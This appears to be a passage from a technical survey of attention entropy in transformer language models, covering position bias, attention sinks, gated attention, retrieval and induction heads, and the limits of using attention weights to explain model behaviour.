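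Suppose the first document gets an attention of 0.0006 and a dummy document in the same position gets 0.0005, while a middle document gets 0.0003 and the dummy there gets 0.0001. The first document has more raw attention, but subtracting the dummy's attention leaves 0.0001 for the first document and 0.0002 for the middle one. When the answer was in the middle of 20 documents, the right document ranked in the top three for 21% of questions by raw attention and 68% by corrected attention, which suggests that the models had in effect identified the relevant text but position bias hid it in the raw values.

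Hsieh and colleagues then used the corrected scores to redistribute attention among the documents, in the last 16 of the 32 layers. These are the percentages of correct answers with 20 documents, before and after the correction. SynthWiki consists of invented encyclopedia articles about fictional people.

| Model and questions | Answer 1st | Answer 10th | Answer 20th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, Natural Questions | 71.9 → 66.4 | 47.3 → 56.2 | 50.7 → 51.8 |
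| Tulu, Natural Questions | 56.9 → 57.2 | 35.3 → 43.1 | 46.6 → 61.5 |
| Vicuna, SynthWiki | 53.7 → 57.8 | 43.6 → 51.2 | 60.2 → 68.8 |
| Tulu, SynthWiki | 80.4 → 82.2 | 60.3 → 75.2 | 95.8 → 96.1 |

The text of the prompts stayed the same, so this is good evidence that attention weights affect the answers. It is weaker evidence about position, because accuracy also rose at the end of the list, where the bias should have been helping. Accuracy probably rose there because the correction also sharpens attention. It passes the corrected scores through a softmax with a temperature of 0.00005, so a difference of 0.0001 between two documents becomes a ratio of 7.4 to 1. A cleaner test would swap the weights on the answer document with those on another document of the same length, which would change where attention goes without changing its entropy.

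Other corrections have had mixed results. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, report experiments that an automated research system designed and ran. The system used attention to sort about 166 documents, moved those with the most attention to the end of the prompt, and then asked the question:

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K | YaRN-Llama-2-7B-64K |
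|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| Sorting once | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| Sorting once, corrected for position | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Sorting five times | 95.5% | 70.7% |

Sorting shows directly that document order matters for these two older models. Correcting for position added nothing in the first model, where the right document already ended up almost last. In the second, it closed only 37% of the gap to repeated sorting. That figure may be too high, because Tang and colleagues chose the reported settings using the same questions they used for the final scores.

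*Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026) found that, in search models that turn a document into a single vector, strong attention corrections improved retrieval of material late in a document but made retrieval of material near the start increasingly worse. A milder correction balanced the two better.

Changing where a model attends does not always change its behaviour. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) raised the attention weight on function tokens, such as punctuation, by 16% to 24%. This had no effect on GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and showed early signs of harming a 3-billion-parameter one. The result doesn't contradict Hsieh and colleagues, because those tokens did not contain the answers.

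### How entropy changes along a sequence

Under a causal mask, later queries can attend to more keys, so entropy can rise through a text even if a head follows the same rule throughout. For a head that attends evenly, the average entropy over all rows of a 1,000-token text is 5.91 nats, and doubling the text's length adds 0.69 nats.

If a head instead favours nearby tokens, with an ALiBi slope of 0.1 and no preference for content, its entropy levels off at 3.30 nats, or about 27 effective tokens, well before token 100. Its normalised entropy therefore keeps falling, from 0.72 at token 100 to 0.36 at token 10,000. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) describes a design between these extremes, in which the entropy over a range of distances grows roughly like $\sqrt{\log t}$, where *t* is the distance at which the range begins.

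*From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) plotted entropy against query position for each head in real models. Entropy stayed close to zero in some heads and varied from one query to the next in others, so a length-matched baseline has to come from the same head.

### Detecting a shift in position

Position bias can redirect a head without changing its entropy at all. Suppose the last of 1,000 tokens is the query, and the head puts 60% of its weight evenly on the ten tokens of a fact in the middle and spreads the rest evenly over the other 990. The table compares this head with two others that have the same weights in different places:

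| Where the 60% goes | Entropy (nats) | Weight on the fact | Average distance | Weight on first, middle and last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fact in the middle | 4.81 | 0.60 | 500 | 0.08, 0.68, 0.08 |
| The last ten tokens | 4.81 | 0.004 | 205 | 0.08, 0.08, 0.68 |
| The first five and last five tokens | 4.81 | 0.004 | 500 | 0.38, 0.08, 0.38 |

Average attention distance detects a shift of attention toward the end of the text but misses a shift toward both ends, the pattern behind a U-shaped curve. Adding up the attention weight in each region of the text detects both. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) does this with regions of fixed length. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) uses a simpler measure, far mass, the total weight beyond a chosen distance. Far mass would show that attention had left distant text, but not which part of that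 text it had left.

A head should attend to the end of the context when the answer is there, so a change in regional weight is not necessarily a fault. Placing the same fact at many positions and averaging the results distinguishes a head that follows the fact, whose average profile is fairly even, from a biased head, which still favours certain regions. When the fact's location is known, the weight on the fact is a more direct measure than any of these.

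A rank correlation between the attention weights of two versions of a model, matched token by token, can show changes that entropy misses. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) reports both measures for models before and after further training. It compares the versions on the same 300 examples at each of two lengths, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. If entropy stays the same but the correlation is low, the head's attention is as concentrated as before but on different tokens.

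## How attention sinks distort entropy readings

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that the first token, the usual attention sink, gets almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B on a typical prompt. This token is usually a marker that opens every text and has no meaning of its own. A head that puts most of its attention on it has low entropy without focusing on any content.

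In 2019, Clark and colleagues found BERT heads that seemed to do nothing. The name "attention sink" comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* by Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023). They wanted models to process endless text while storing keys and values only for recent tokens. Perplexity jumped by orders of magnitude when they discarded the keys and values of the first few tokens, and keeping those of four initial tokens brought it back down. They also trained a 160-million-parameter model with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text, and it needed to keep only that token in addition to the recent ones.

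### How a sink forms

The causal mask makes the first token a natural sink, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains. Every later token can attend to it, but it can attend only to itself, so its vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the remaining steps in models that normalise token vectors before each attention layer:

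1. A few early feedforward layers make a handful of components of the token's vector extremely large.
2. Skip connections carry these components through the following layers.
3. Normalisation makes all the other components tiny by comparison, which leaves nearly the same vector in every prompt.
4. The key matrix turns this vector into a key that points away from the other keys, and the queries of many heads line up with it.

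In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token's key in LLaMA3-8B was much shorter than the others, but its logits were still the highest because the queries pointed in nearly the same direction as that key. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token got more than 30% of its weight on average. By that measure, 99% of the heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens. When the input was a single repeated token, none did, because every position then had the same vector.

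Sinks also depend on the rule that attention weights sum to 1. Gu and colleagues trained a 60-million-parameter model in which sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and 18% of heads ended up with one. With a sigmoid that scored each token independently, only 0.4% of heads had a sink. When they divided the sigmoid scores by their sum, so that the weights again added up to 1, the figure rose to 30%. The models predicted text about equally well. In a model with a billion parameters, unnormalised sigmoid attention cut the figure from 45% to 2.5% but raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

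The training task also affects how much attention the sink receives. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained models of about a million parameters to look up a value in a sequence. When the models also had to predict the next token at every position, the first token received 31.6% of the attention. When they were trained only on the final answer, it received 4.9%, and they found the value about as often. This fits the idea that heads use a sink at positions where they have nothing to look up. But the 31.6% is the average of three runs (46%, 9% and 41%), so the size of the effect is uncertain.

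### What a sink does for a head

Let *s* be the weight on the sink, and let $\pi_j=a_j/(1-s)$ be the weight on each other token *j* after rescaling, so that the $\pi_j$ sum to 1. The head's output is then

$$o=s\,v_{\text{sink}}+(1-s)\sum_j \pi_j v_j.$$

The sink's value vector is typically close to zero, so the head's output is roughly the average of the other values, multiplied by 1 − *s*, where *s* is the sink's attention weight. A head with 95% of its weight on the sink adds only a twentieth of what it would add without the sink. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, describe 1 − *s* as a gate determined by each head's own attention weights. When they set the first token's value vector to exactly zero, performance barely changed.

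Gu and colleagues provide more evidence that a sink needs no content. They gave every head an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero. In the trained model, 73% of heads used this key as their sink, none used the first token, and the loss barely changed.

Barbero and colleagues found a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. Its entropy is low in both cases, so low entropy alone doesn't show whether the head is active or idle.

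Barbero and colleagues argue that idle heads are useful because they limit how much tokens mix, which helps a deep model avoid rank collapse. When they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread further through the other tokens' vectors if the opening marker was missing. This is weak evidence, because removing the marker can break a model. In a smaller model trained with the marker always first, removing it eliminated the sinks but raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

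Their experiment with training length is more convincing. Models with about 120 million parameters developed almost no sinks when trained on 128-token texts and many more when trained on longer texts, where attention has more tokens to mix. All the models reached similar losses.

Barbero and colleagues also expected larger models to have stronger sinks. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads with at least 80% of their attention weight on the first token rose from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. But Gu and colleagues, who used the 30% threshold, found that sinks increased with model size in only one of five model families, Pythia.

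Sinks may carry some information. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis arguing that they carry global information that affects what a model writes. In models that process images and text, sinks can also form on image patches. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that, in the layer where these sinks were strongest, they received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the magnitude of the attention output.

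### Separating the sink from the content

Because a sink takes weight without contributing much, it makes sense to measure its weight and the spread of the remaining weight separately. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, do this with an exact identity. Each token other than the sink has weight $(1-s)\pi_j$, so the entropy of the row is

$$H=-s\log s-\sum_j(1-s)\pi_j\log\bigl((1-s)\pi_j\bigr).$$

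The logarithm of the product is $\log(1-s)+\log\pi_j$. Since the $\pi_j$ sum to 1, the first part of this adds up to $-(1-s)\log(1-s)$, and the row's entropy becomes

$$H=\underbrace{-s\log s-(1-s)\log(1-s)}_{H_b(s)}+(1-s)\,H(\pi).$$

Here $H_b(s)$ is the entropy of the split between the sink and all other tokens, and is at most 0.69 nats. $H(\pi)$ is the content entropy, which is the entropy of the row after removing the sink and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1. As the sink's weight $s$ grows, the factor $1-s$ that multiplies the content entropy shrinks. If the content weight is spread evenly over 50 tokens, raw entropy falls as $s$ rises above 1/51, so practically any growth of the sink lowers it.

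The table shows four heads that each divide their content weight evenly over some number of tokens:

| Head | Weight on the sink | Content tokens | Raw entropy (nats) | Content entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sink, broad content | 0.20 | 50 | 3.63 | 3.91 |
| Strong sink, broad content | 0.80 | 50 | 1.28 | 3.91 |
| Weak sink, narrow content | 0.20 | 3 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Almost no sink, narrow content | 0.05 | 3 | 1.24 | 1.10 |

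Sinks can cause a false alarm or hide a real change. If the first head changes into the second, raw entropy falls by almost two thirds, although the head's preferences among content tokens are exactly the same. If the second changes into the fourth, its attention to content narrows from 50 tokens to three, but raw entropy hardly changes.

They can also reverse a comparison between heads. Papamichalis and Ruane give an example with three tokens, the first of which is the sink:

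| Attention row | $H_b(s)$ | $(1-s)H(\pi)$ | Raw entropy | Content entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.025, 0.025) | 0.199 | 0.035 | 0.233 | 0.693 |
| (0.5, 0.4995, 0.0005) | 0.693 | 0.004 | 0.697 | 0.008 |

The row with 95% of its attention on the sink looks more concentrated by raw entropy, but its content entropy is the maximum possible. The other row puts 99.9% of its content weight on one token.

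Content entropy can also mislead when reported alone. When the sink has 99% of the weight, content entropy measures how the head divides the remaining 1%, which may have no effect on the output. Papamichalis and Ruane therefore recommend reporting the sink's weight alongside content entropy.

Both quantities also have to come from individual rows, because the identity doesn't hold for averages. Suppose one row puts 98% of its attention on the sink and has a content entropy of 4 nats, while another has no sink and a content entropy of 0. The average of $(1-s)H(\pi)$ is 0.04 nats, but multiplying the average of $1-s$ by the average content entropy gives 1.02 nats.

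### Choosing which tokens to remove

Dropping the first token isn't always enough, because sinks can also form on full stops and line breaks, as Gu and colleagues note. Suppose a head puts 50% of its weight on the first token, 45% on a line break and spreads the rest evenly over 50 words. Dropping only the first token gives a content entropy of 0.72 nats, which looks like sharp focus, but dropping both sinks gives 3.91 nats.

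Other common versions of entropy don't solve this problem. Li and colleagues left the sink in all four of their versions. Their fixed-position version always includes the first token, and top-*k* entropy keeps any strong sink.

Nor is removing the sink always right, because its weight can carry useful information about a head. Papamichalis and Ruane disabled the 20% of heads that most resembled another head in the same model, and measured the resemblance with and without the sink:

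| Model | Perplexity with all heads | Sink kept in the comparison | Sink dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3 | 2,094 | 70.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 20.4 | 33.4 | 593 |

Keeping the sink gave very bad results in the Llama model, as did dropping it in the Pythia model. Papamichalis and Ruane suspected that the sink's weight is informative when it varies a lot between heads. They tested a rule based on this idea on three new models. It yielded a correct prediction for one, a wrong prediction for another, and no prediction for the third.

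### Measurements in trained models

Papamichalis and Ruane compared raw and content entropy in ten trained models: GPT-2, a Qwen2.5 model, two Llama 3.2 models, five Pythia models and a Vision Transformer. Depending on the model, the two measures moved in opposite directions at 9% to 47% of the steps from one layer to the next. The rate was lowest in the Vision Transformer (one of 11 steps), where the sink had only 4% of the attention weight, and highest in Llama-3.2-1B (seven of 15 steps), where it had 84%. Anyone using a plot of raw entropy to track content entropy across the layers of that Llama model would get the direction wrong almost half the time.

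They also followed five Pythia models through training. Before doing so, they predicted that raw entropy would fall as sinks grew while the dispersion of the content weights stayed about the same. Their measure of dispersion takes the logarithm of every content weight, subtracts the average, and adds up the squares before taking the square root. The results did not confirm the prediction:

| Pythia model | Fall in raw entropy (nats) | Change in content dispersion | Share of the fall not due to lower content entropy |
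|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.78 | 57% | 30% |
| 160 million | 1.55 | 72% | 53% |
| 410 million | 2.11 | 85% | 70% |
| 1 billion | 1.58 | 16% | 95% |
| 1.4 billion | 2.01 | 42% | 79% |

Dispersion was roughly stable only in the 1-billion-parameter model. The last column comes from an exploratory analysis that used content entropy instead. The two measures can give different results because changes in tiny weights strongly affect dispersion but barely affect entropy. That is a good reason to prefer content entropy here, but the analysis still needs to be repeated on new models with the measure chosen in advance.

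Each share in the last column is 1 minus the ratio of the fall in content entropy to the fall in raw entropy. This probably understates the sink's effect. Suppose the sink's weight rises from 0 to 0.6 while content entropy falls from 4.0 to 3.4 nats. Raw entropy then falls from 4.00 to 2.03. Under the formula, content accounts for 0.6 of the 1.97 nats, and the sink's share is 70%. But once the sink has 60% of the weight, the same fall in content entropy lowers raw entropy by only 0.24 nats, which would make the sink's share 88%.

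The choice of tokens may bias the result in the opposite direction. To compare all queries on the same keys, Papamichalis and Ruane kept only the attention to the first 64 tokens and took queries from later in the text. This excluded each query's own token and, for most queries, its nearest neighbours. If a head puts 30% of its attention on the sink, 50% on the previous token and 20% on the early text, dropping the previous token and rescaling the rest raises the sink's share to 60%. If heads learned during training to focus on the previous token, this analysis would miss the sharpening and exaggerate the sink. Changing the window to 32 or 128 tokens made little difference when they compared heads in finished models, but they did not run that check on the training curves.

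All five models belong to one family because the computing budget did not allow for a second. Sinks cause most of the fall in entropy in four of the models, but in the smallest, most of it comes from a fall in content entropy.

### Entropy in models with gates or learned sinks

Some newer models give heads another way to stay idle. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate that multiplies each component of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token's vector. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. Qwen3-Next uses such a gate, as does Kimi K3 in its softmax attention layers.

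A gate scales a head's output as 1 − *s* does, but it acts outside the attention row. In the 15-billion-parameter model its average value was 0.116, so most head outputs were close to zero most of the time. Entropy doesn't measure this, because a gate near zero suppresses a head's output however its attention is distributed. Raw entropy is mostly content entropy in a gated model but mainly reflects the sink in an ordinary one, so comparing the two directly makes little sense.

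Adding a gate doesn't always remove the sink. In the tiny models that Rizwan and colleagues trained, the gates stayed mostly open, averaging 0.686. The first token's share of attention fell only from 31.6% to 26.1%, well within the variation between runs. Entropy fell from 1.63 to 1.40 nats, although a weaker sink would normally raise it.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS instead has a learned sink like the one in BlockSearch. The weights on real tokens then sum to less than 1, and the entropy depends on how one treats the missing weight. If the learned sink takes 95% of the attention and 50 tokens share the rest evenly, the entropy formula gives 0.35 nats on the unscaled token weights. Including the sink as an extra token gives 0.39, and rescaling the token weights to sum to 1 gives 3.91.

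### Rereading reports of entropy collapse

Zhai and colleagues computed entropy from whole attention rows, so a growing sink would count towards the collapse they describe. Some decline in entropy is normal in language models. Raw entropy in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model fell from 3.63 to 1.52 nats during a run that produced a working model. A gradual fall of one or two nats while sinks form is therefore not a warning sign in itself.

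This explanation is most plausible for Hong and Lee's results, because they saw entropy fall in LLaMA and GPT-2 models, and models of this kind develop strong sinks. Sink growth could account for part of that fall, but it doesn't obviously explain why gradients grew at the same time.

The Vision Transformer failures look different, because gradual sink growth in a healthy run would explain neither the divergence nor the immediate drop in entropy after the temperature cut. Papamichalis and Ruane also found a very weak sink in the Vision Transformer they measured, but they counted only the classification token, and image models can have sinks on patches too. A sudden collapse onto one patch would raise *s* just as a harmless sink does, so even separating sink from content would not show that such a run was safe.

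Sinks may also do some harm in training. Qiu and colleagues found that gated models had far fewer loss spikes, and one with 1.7 billion parameters trained well at a learning rate of 0.008, where the ordinary version diverged. They suggest that the very large activations that usually accompany sinks make rounding errors worse. The gate cut the average largest activation from 1,053 to 94. But a sink can remain without such large activations. Gating the value vectors instead reduced the largest activation to 125, while the first token still received 30% of the attention. If Qiu and colleagues are right, the size of the activations is a better warning of unstable training than the sink's weight or the entropy it lowers.

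Logging three numbers for each head during training could distinguish these cases: the weight on its most-attended token, the length of that token's value vector, and the entropy of the remaining weights. With an ordinary sink, the value vector is short, so the head adds little to the output. In the malignant collapse that Qi and colleagues described, a long value vector would add the same large contribution to every position.

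## When low or high entropy reflects useful work

An attention sink lowers a head's entropy without any focus on content, but low entropy can also mean that a head is attending to the token its task requires. To tell these cases apart, we need heads whose correct behaviour is known. The simplest examples come from small models trained on artificial tasks with one correct attention pattern.

### Entropy falls as a model learns a known pattern

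Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained a transformer with one layer and eight heads on sequences of 32 bits. The first 16 bits were random. Each of the other 16 was 1 if an odd number of three specific bits from the first 16 were 1, and 0 otherwise. A matrix, fixed for the whole run, determined which three bits were used for each output bit. The model was not given this matrix, so it had to learn which positions to attend to.

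The loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped suddenly, each time because the model had learned one row of the matrix. Between steps 2,500 and 3,000 of one run, the loss for a single output bit fell to zero as the entropy of two heads fell. Before the drop, the two heads spread their attention roughly evenly for that output, and afterward they jointly attended to the correct bits. Attention spread evenly over 16 bits has an entropy of 2.77 nats, compared with 1.10 nats over three bits.

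The task helps explain why learning is so abrupt. Given only two of the three bits, the answer is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a model that attends to two correct bits does no better than guessing. The loss can't improve until the model also attends to the third.

Baherwani and colleagues tested whether finding the pattern was the hard part by adding a constant *c* to the logits of the correct bits in every head. With *c* = 4, for example, three correct bits among 16 with otherwise equal logits would get 93% of the weight instead of 19%, and entropy would fall from 2.77 to 1.47 nats. The models with the added constant learned smoothly and almost at once. When the task was made harder by having each output depend on eight bits, the ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while the model with the constant converged in under 1,000.

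A sudden fall in entropy destabilised training in Zhai and colleagues' temperature experiment, whereas the imposed fall in entropy here made training much easier. The models are very different, but one likely reason is that lowering the temperature sharpens whatever attention pattern a head already has, while this intervention directs attention to the right tokens. Adding the same constant to three wrong bits would be a useful control, because it would lower entropy just as much.

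The correct entropy also depends on the task. With 32 input bits, the models almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all 32. Attending only to one bit gives an entropy of 0, while attending equally to all 32 gives the maximum, 3.47 nats. An untrained head already attends roughly equally to all the bits. When an output depends on 16 bits, the correct pattern has an entropy of 2.77 nats, only about 0.69 below an untrained head's.

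Baherwani and colleagues averaged each head's attention over a batch of inputs before computing its entropy. This does little harm here because the correct positions are the same for every input. In heads that copy, the target position changes from one text to the next, so averaging would make a focused head look diffuse.

### Learning to copy in language models

Baherwani and colleagues also studied Pythia language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs with different random seeds at each size. In one task, the model received a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and had to supply that number. The probability of the correct answer stayed very low and then jumped between two checkpoints. Over the same interval, two heads went from roughly even attention to sharp focus, one on the previous token and the other on the token the model had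 to copy.

They then tested whether the new attention patterns caused the improvement. They ran the later version on the prompt, recorded its attention weights, and put those weights into the earlier version, one head at a time. Inserting the weights of the 16 most helpful heads together recovered most of the improvement, with everything else in the earlier version unchanged. This is much stronger evidence that the patterns caused the improvement than a fall in entropy that coincides with learning.

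The study's main weakness is that it chose the 16 heads on the same prompt it used to measure the effect. In the 410-million-parameter models, different prompts for the copying task shared only 23% of the selected heads on average, though this is above the 5% expected by chance.

Some of the improvement came from attention moving to a more relevant word. In a sentence where the correct next word was "Mary", one head at first put considerable weight on "John" and later put most of its weight on "Mary". Entropy can fail to show such a shift because it doesn't depend on which word receives the weight.

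### Induction heads and retrieval heads

The copying pattern above belongs to an induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text contains the fragments "atten" and "tion" in succession, and "atten" then appears again. The model can predict "tion" in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head adds information about "atten" to the vector of "tion".
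2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "atten" matches the key of the token that followed the first one.
3. The head passes on the value of "tion", which raises the probability that "tion" comes next.

A previous-token head has nearly zero entropy on every text, and its attention matrix is sparse but has high rank, as in benign collapse. An induction head's entropy depends on the text. It can be close to zero when there is one earlier match. If the same pair has occurred five times and the head attends evenly to all five copies, its entropy is 1.61 nats and the prediction is just as good. When there is no match, the head may put its weight on a sink, which also gives near-zero entropy.

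Retrieval heads copy facts from a long context into the answer. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes the usual way to find them. Researchers hide a short passage in irrelevant text and ask a question that the passage answers. While the model writes the answer, a head scores a hit whenever the token it attends to most is in the passage and matches the token being written. The head's retrieval score is its number of hits divided by the number of tokens in the passage. This method can miss heads that find relevant text without copying it word for word.

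A head can have a high retrieval score without low entropy, because the score depends only on which token gets the most weight. Suppose a head gives 2% of its weight to the correct token out of 4,000 and spreads the rest evenly. This counts as a hit, even though the head's normalised entropy is 0.99.

These heads matter for retrieval. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), masking all 87 retrieval heads of an OLMo-2 model cut its recall of hidden facts from 100% to zero, while masking 87 random other heads did no harm. The same test on a Qwen2.5 model with 58 retrieval heads cut recall to 58%, so the model could still find many of the facts by another route. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) gives examples in which models without their retrieval heads lost track of names, the required answer format and their own reasoning. This suggests that the heads also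 retrieve what a model has already written.

Few studies seem to compare the entropy of these heads on and off task. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* measures entropy at the relevant queries, those that predict the first three tokens of the answer. But it averages over heads and layers, so its figures don't isolate the heads that retrieve.

### Broad attention in a counting task

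Some tasks require a head to attend to many tokens. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied a small model (four layers of eight heads) that counted how often certain items occurred in a long text. The model either gave the count immediately or first listed the items one by one. Answering immediately should favour heads that attend to all the items at once, while listing should favour heads that find the next item.

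The study scores broad heads with a formula that uses entropy. If a head gives the *N* items a total weight *M*, and *H* is the entropy of that weight after rescaling it to sum to 1, the score is

$$B=\frac{M\,e^{H}}{N}.$$

If a head puts 60% of its attention on ten items, the score is 0.6 when it covers all ten evenly and 0.06 when it attends to only one of them. Higher entropy improves the score, but only when the attention is on the items. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a long text would score close to zero because *M* would be tiny. Entropy is more informative here because the formula applies it to tokens known to matter, but this requires someone to label those tokens.

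Disabling the four broadest heads reduced the accuracy of immediate counts to 7%, compared with an average of 15% after disabling other heads from the same layers. When the model listed the items, disabling the eight most targeted heads reduced its accuracy at finding the next item to 68.2%, compared with 77.3% for the controls, a difference of about eight of 88 inputs. These results suggest that the selected heads contribute to the task, but don't show that the model depends on them alone.

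### Concentrated and diffuse tokens in reasoning

Li and colleagues studied reinforcement learning on mathematics and asked whether tokens with diffuse attention contribute something that other tokens do not. They ranked the tokens of each response by normalised entropy and called the lowest 20% anchors and the highest 20% explorers.

Words such as "so", "because" and "wait" tended to have low attention entropy, while "divide", "minus" and parts of formulas tended to have high entropy. In one worked solution, entropy was high while the model set up the problem, fell during routine algebra, and rose again when the model used a result in the next step. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model shifting between relying on a few earlier tokens and combining many, but one example isn't enough to establish that.

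The training results show that diffuse tokens can be useful but are hard to learn from alone. AIME, a mathematics competition, was the hardest of the four tests:

| Tokens used in training | AIME score | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| All, weighted equally | 5.83 | 34.39 |
| Random 20% | 8.12 | 33.70 |
| Anchors only | 5.60 | 31.72 |
| Explorers only, all eight runs | 4.62 | 22.10 |
| Explorers only, the three runs that did not collapse | 12.31 | 35.80 |
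| All, favouring low entropy first and high entropy later | 9.75 | 37.15 |
| All, favouring high entropy first and low entropy later | 3.78 | 36.85 |

The three surviving explorer runs did better on AIME than any other method, but picking out successful runs afterwards makes a method look better than it is. The last two rows are better evidence because they keep every token and don't select runs this way. Both beat equal weighting on average, and the order made little difference overall, but starting with the anchors was much better on AIME.

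Whether anchors or explorers attended to more distant text depended on which of four definitions of entropy Li and colleagues used:

| Entropy used to rank tokens | Which group attended further away |
|---|---|
| Normalised | Anchors, slightly |
| Raw | Explorers, by a wide margin |
| Raw, first 512 response tokens only | Explorers, by much less |
| Raw, 256 largest weights only | Little difference |

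The order reverses because ranking by raw entropy selects more tokens from late in a response, where there is more distant text to attend to. Under all four definitions, the same share of attention fell on fewer positions for anchors than for explorers. This is reassuring but expected, since entropy itself measures concentration.

The spread of entropy values within a group of tokens does not directly indicate instability. In several settings, explorers had a narrower range of entropies than anchors or the full set of tokens, yet training on explorers alone usually collapsed. The instability was visible in the explorer gradients, which could be large and whose alignment with the gradient from all tokens varied greatly during training. A monitor that flagged only a wide spread of entropy values would have missed this.

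Li and colleagues averaged attention across a layer's heads before computing entropy, so an explorer token may also gather information through several heads that each focus narrowly on different targets.

### Interference or gathering?

Research on human reading has mostly treated diffuse attention as a sign of difficulty. On one theory, a reader who reaches a verb must retrieve its subject from memory, and similar nouns interfere with the retrieval. Ryu and Lewis (2021), in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, found that similar distractors also make a transformer's attention more diffuse.

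Ryu and Lewis (2022), in *Using Transformer Language Models to Integrate Surprisal, Entropy, and Working Memory Retrieval*, compared attention entropy with the time people took to read 485 sentences from natural stories. Entropy at one word helped predict the reading time of the next, even after they accounted for surprisal (how improbable each word was according to the model's predictions). *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026) also found that reading-time models need both measures.

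Attention entropy does not perfectly match human reading difficulty. In a grammatical sentence such as "The slogan on the poster was designed by", the second singular noun affects the model's attention entropy, but people do not reliably read more slowly. Ryu and Lewis suggest that the effect is too small to notice once entropy is averaged over all heads.

Diffuse attention may also be needed to collect enough information about the current word. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes this point, crediting a 2025 article by Ryu and Lewis. Attention spread over relevant words can have the same entropy as attention spread over distractors. At the verb in "The cook, the waiter and the guest were late", a head that divides its weight evenly over the three nouns is gathering all the parts of the subject. At the verb in "The cook behind the waiter and the guest was late",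 the same division puts two thirds of the weight on distractors. The entropy is 1.10 nats in both sentences, so distinguishing the two cases requires knowledge of the grammar.

### What attention weights leave out

Even when we know which token a head should attend to, the attention weights don't measure how much that token affects the answer. Because value vectors differ in length, a token with less attention can contribute more. For example, 20% of the weight on a vector of length 10 adds a vector of length 2, while 80% on a vector of length 1 adds one of length 0.8.

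By the middle layers, the vector at a position can also contain information from other tokens. The vector at a full stop, for example, may contain information from the whole sentence, so a head that attends to it could be retrieving a name from the start of the sentence. Later layers may then amplify the head's output, leave it unused or cancel it with the output of another head.

Researchers disable an attention head (ablation) to test whether its output matters, and redirect its attention to test whether it matters which token it attends to.

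In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) redirected the attention of four GPT-2 heads that usually attend from a verb to its subject. Their sentences had a subject and a distractor noun, as in "The woman by the window is". They measured whether the model preferred a next word that suited the woman, such as "amused", or one that suited the window, such as "dusty". A score of 1 means the model behaves as if the subject were the only noun, and 0 means it behaves as if the distractor were.

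The ordinary model averaged 0.94. When Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to put their entire weight on the distractor, the average fell only to 0.72, so the model still usually treated the woman as the subject. For comparison, they also forced the heads to attend only to the subject. Those attention rows have zero entropy in both forced conditions, so comparing the two isolates the effect of which word the heads attend to.

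The four heads had only a slightly clearer effect than random ones. In 12% of resampled comparisons, four random heads had a larger effect on the choice between the two words. When Timkey and Linzen looked at the probabilities of all possible next words, the figure was 3.5%, which is below the usual 5% significance threshold. The study used one small model and 48 sentences, but it shows that a sharp and grammatically sensible attention pattern can have only a modest effect on the output.

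### When ablation misleads

A small effect from disabling a head doesn't prove that the head normally contributes little. Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject may also be available elsewhere in the network. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the score of the correct word, and a total of 2 is enough for the model to choose it. Disabling either head alone leaves the answer unchanged, so neither seems to matter when tested individually, but disabling both makes the answer wrong.

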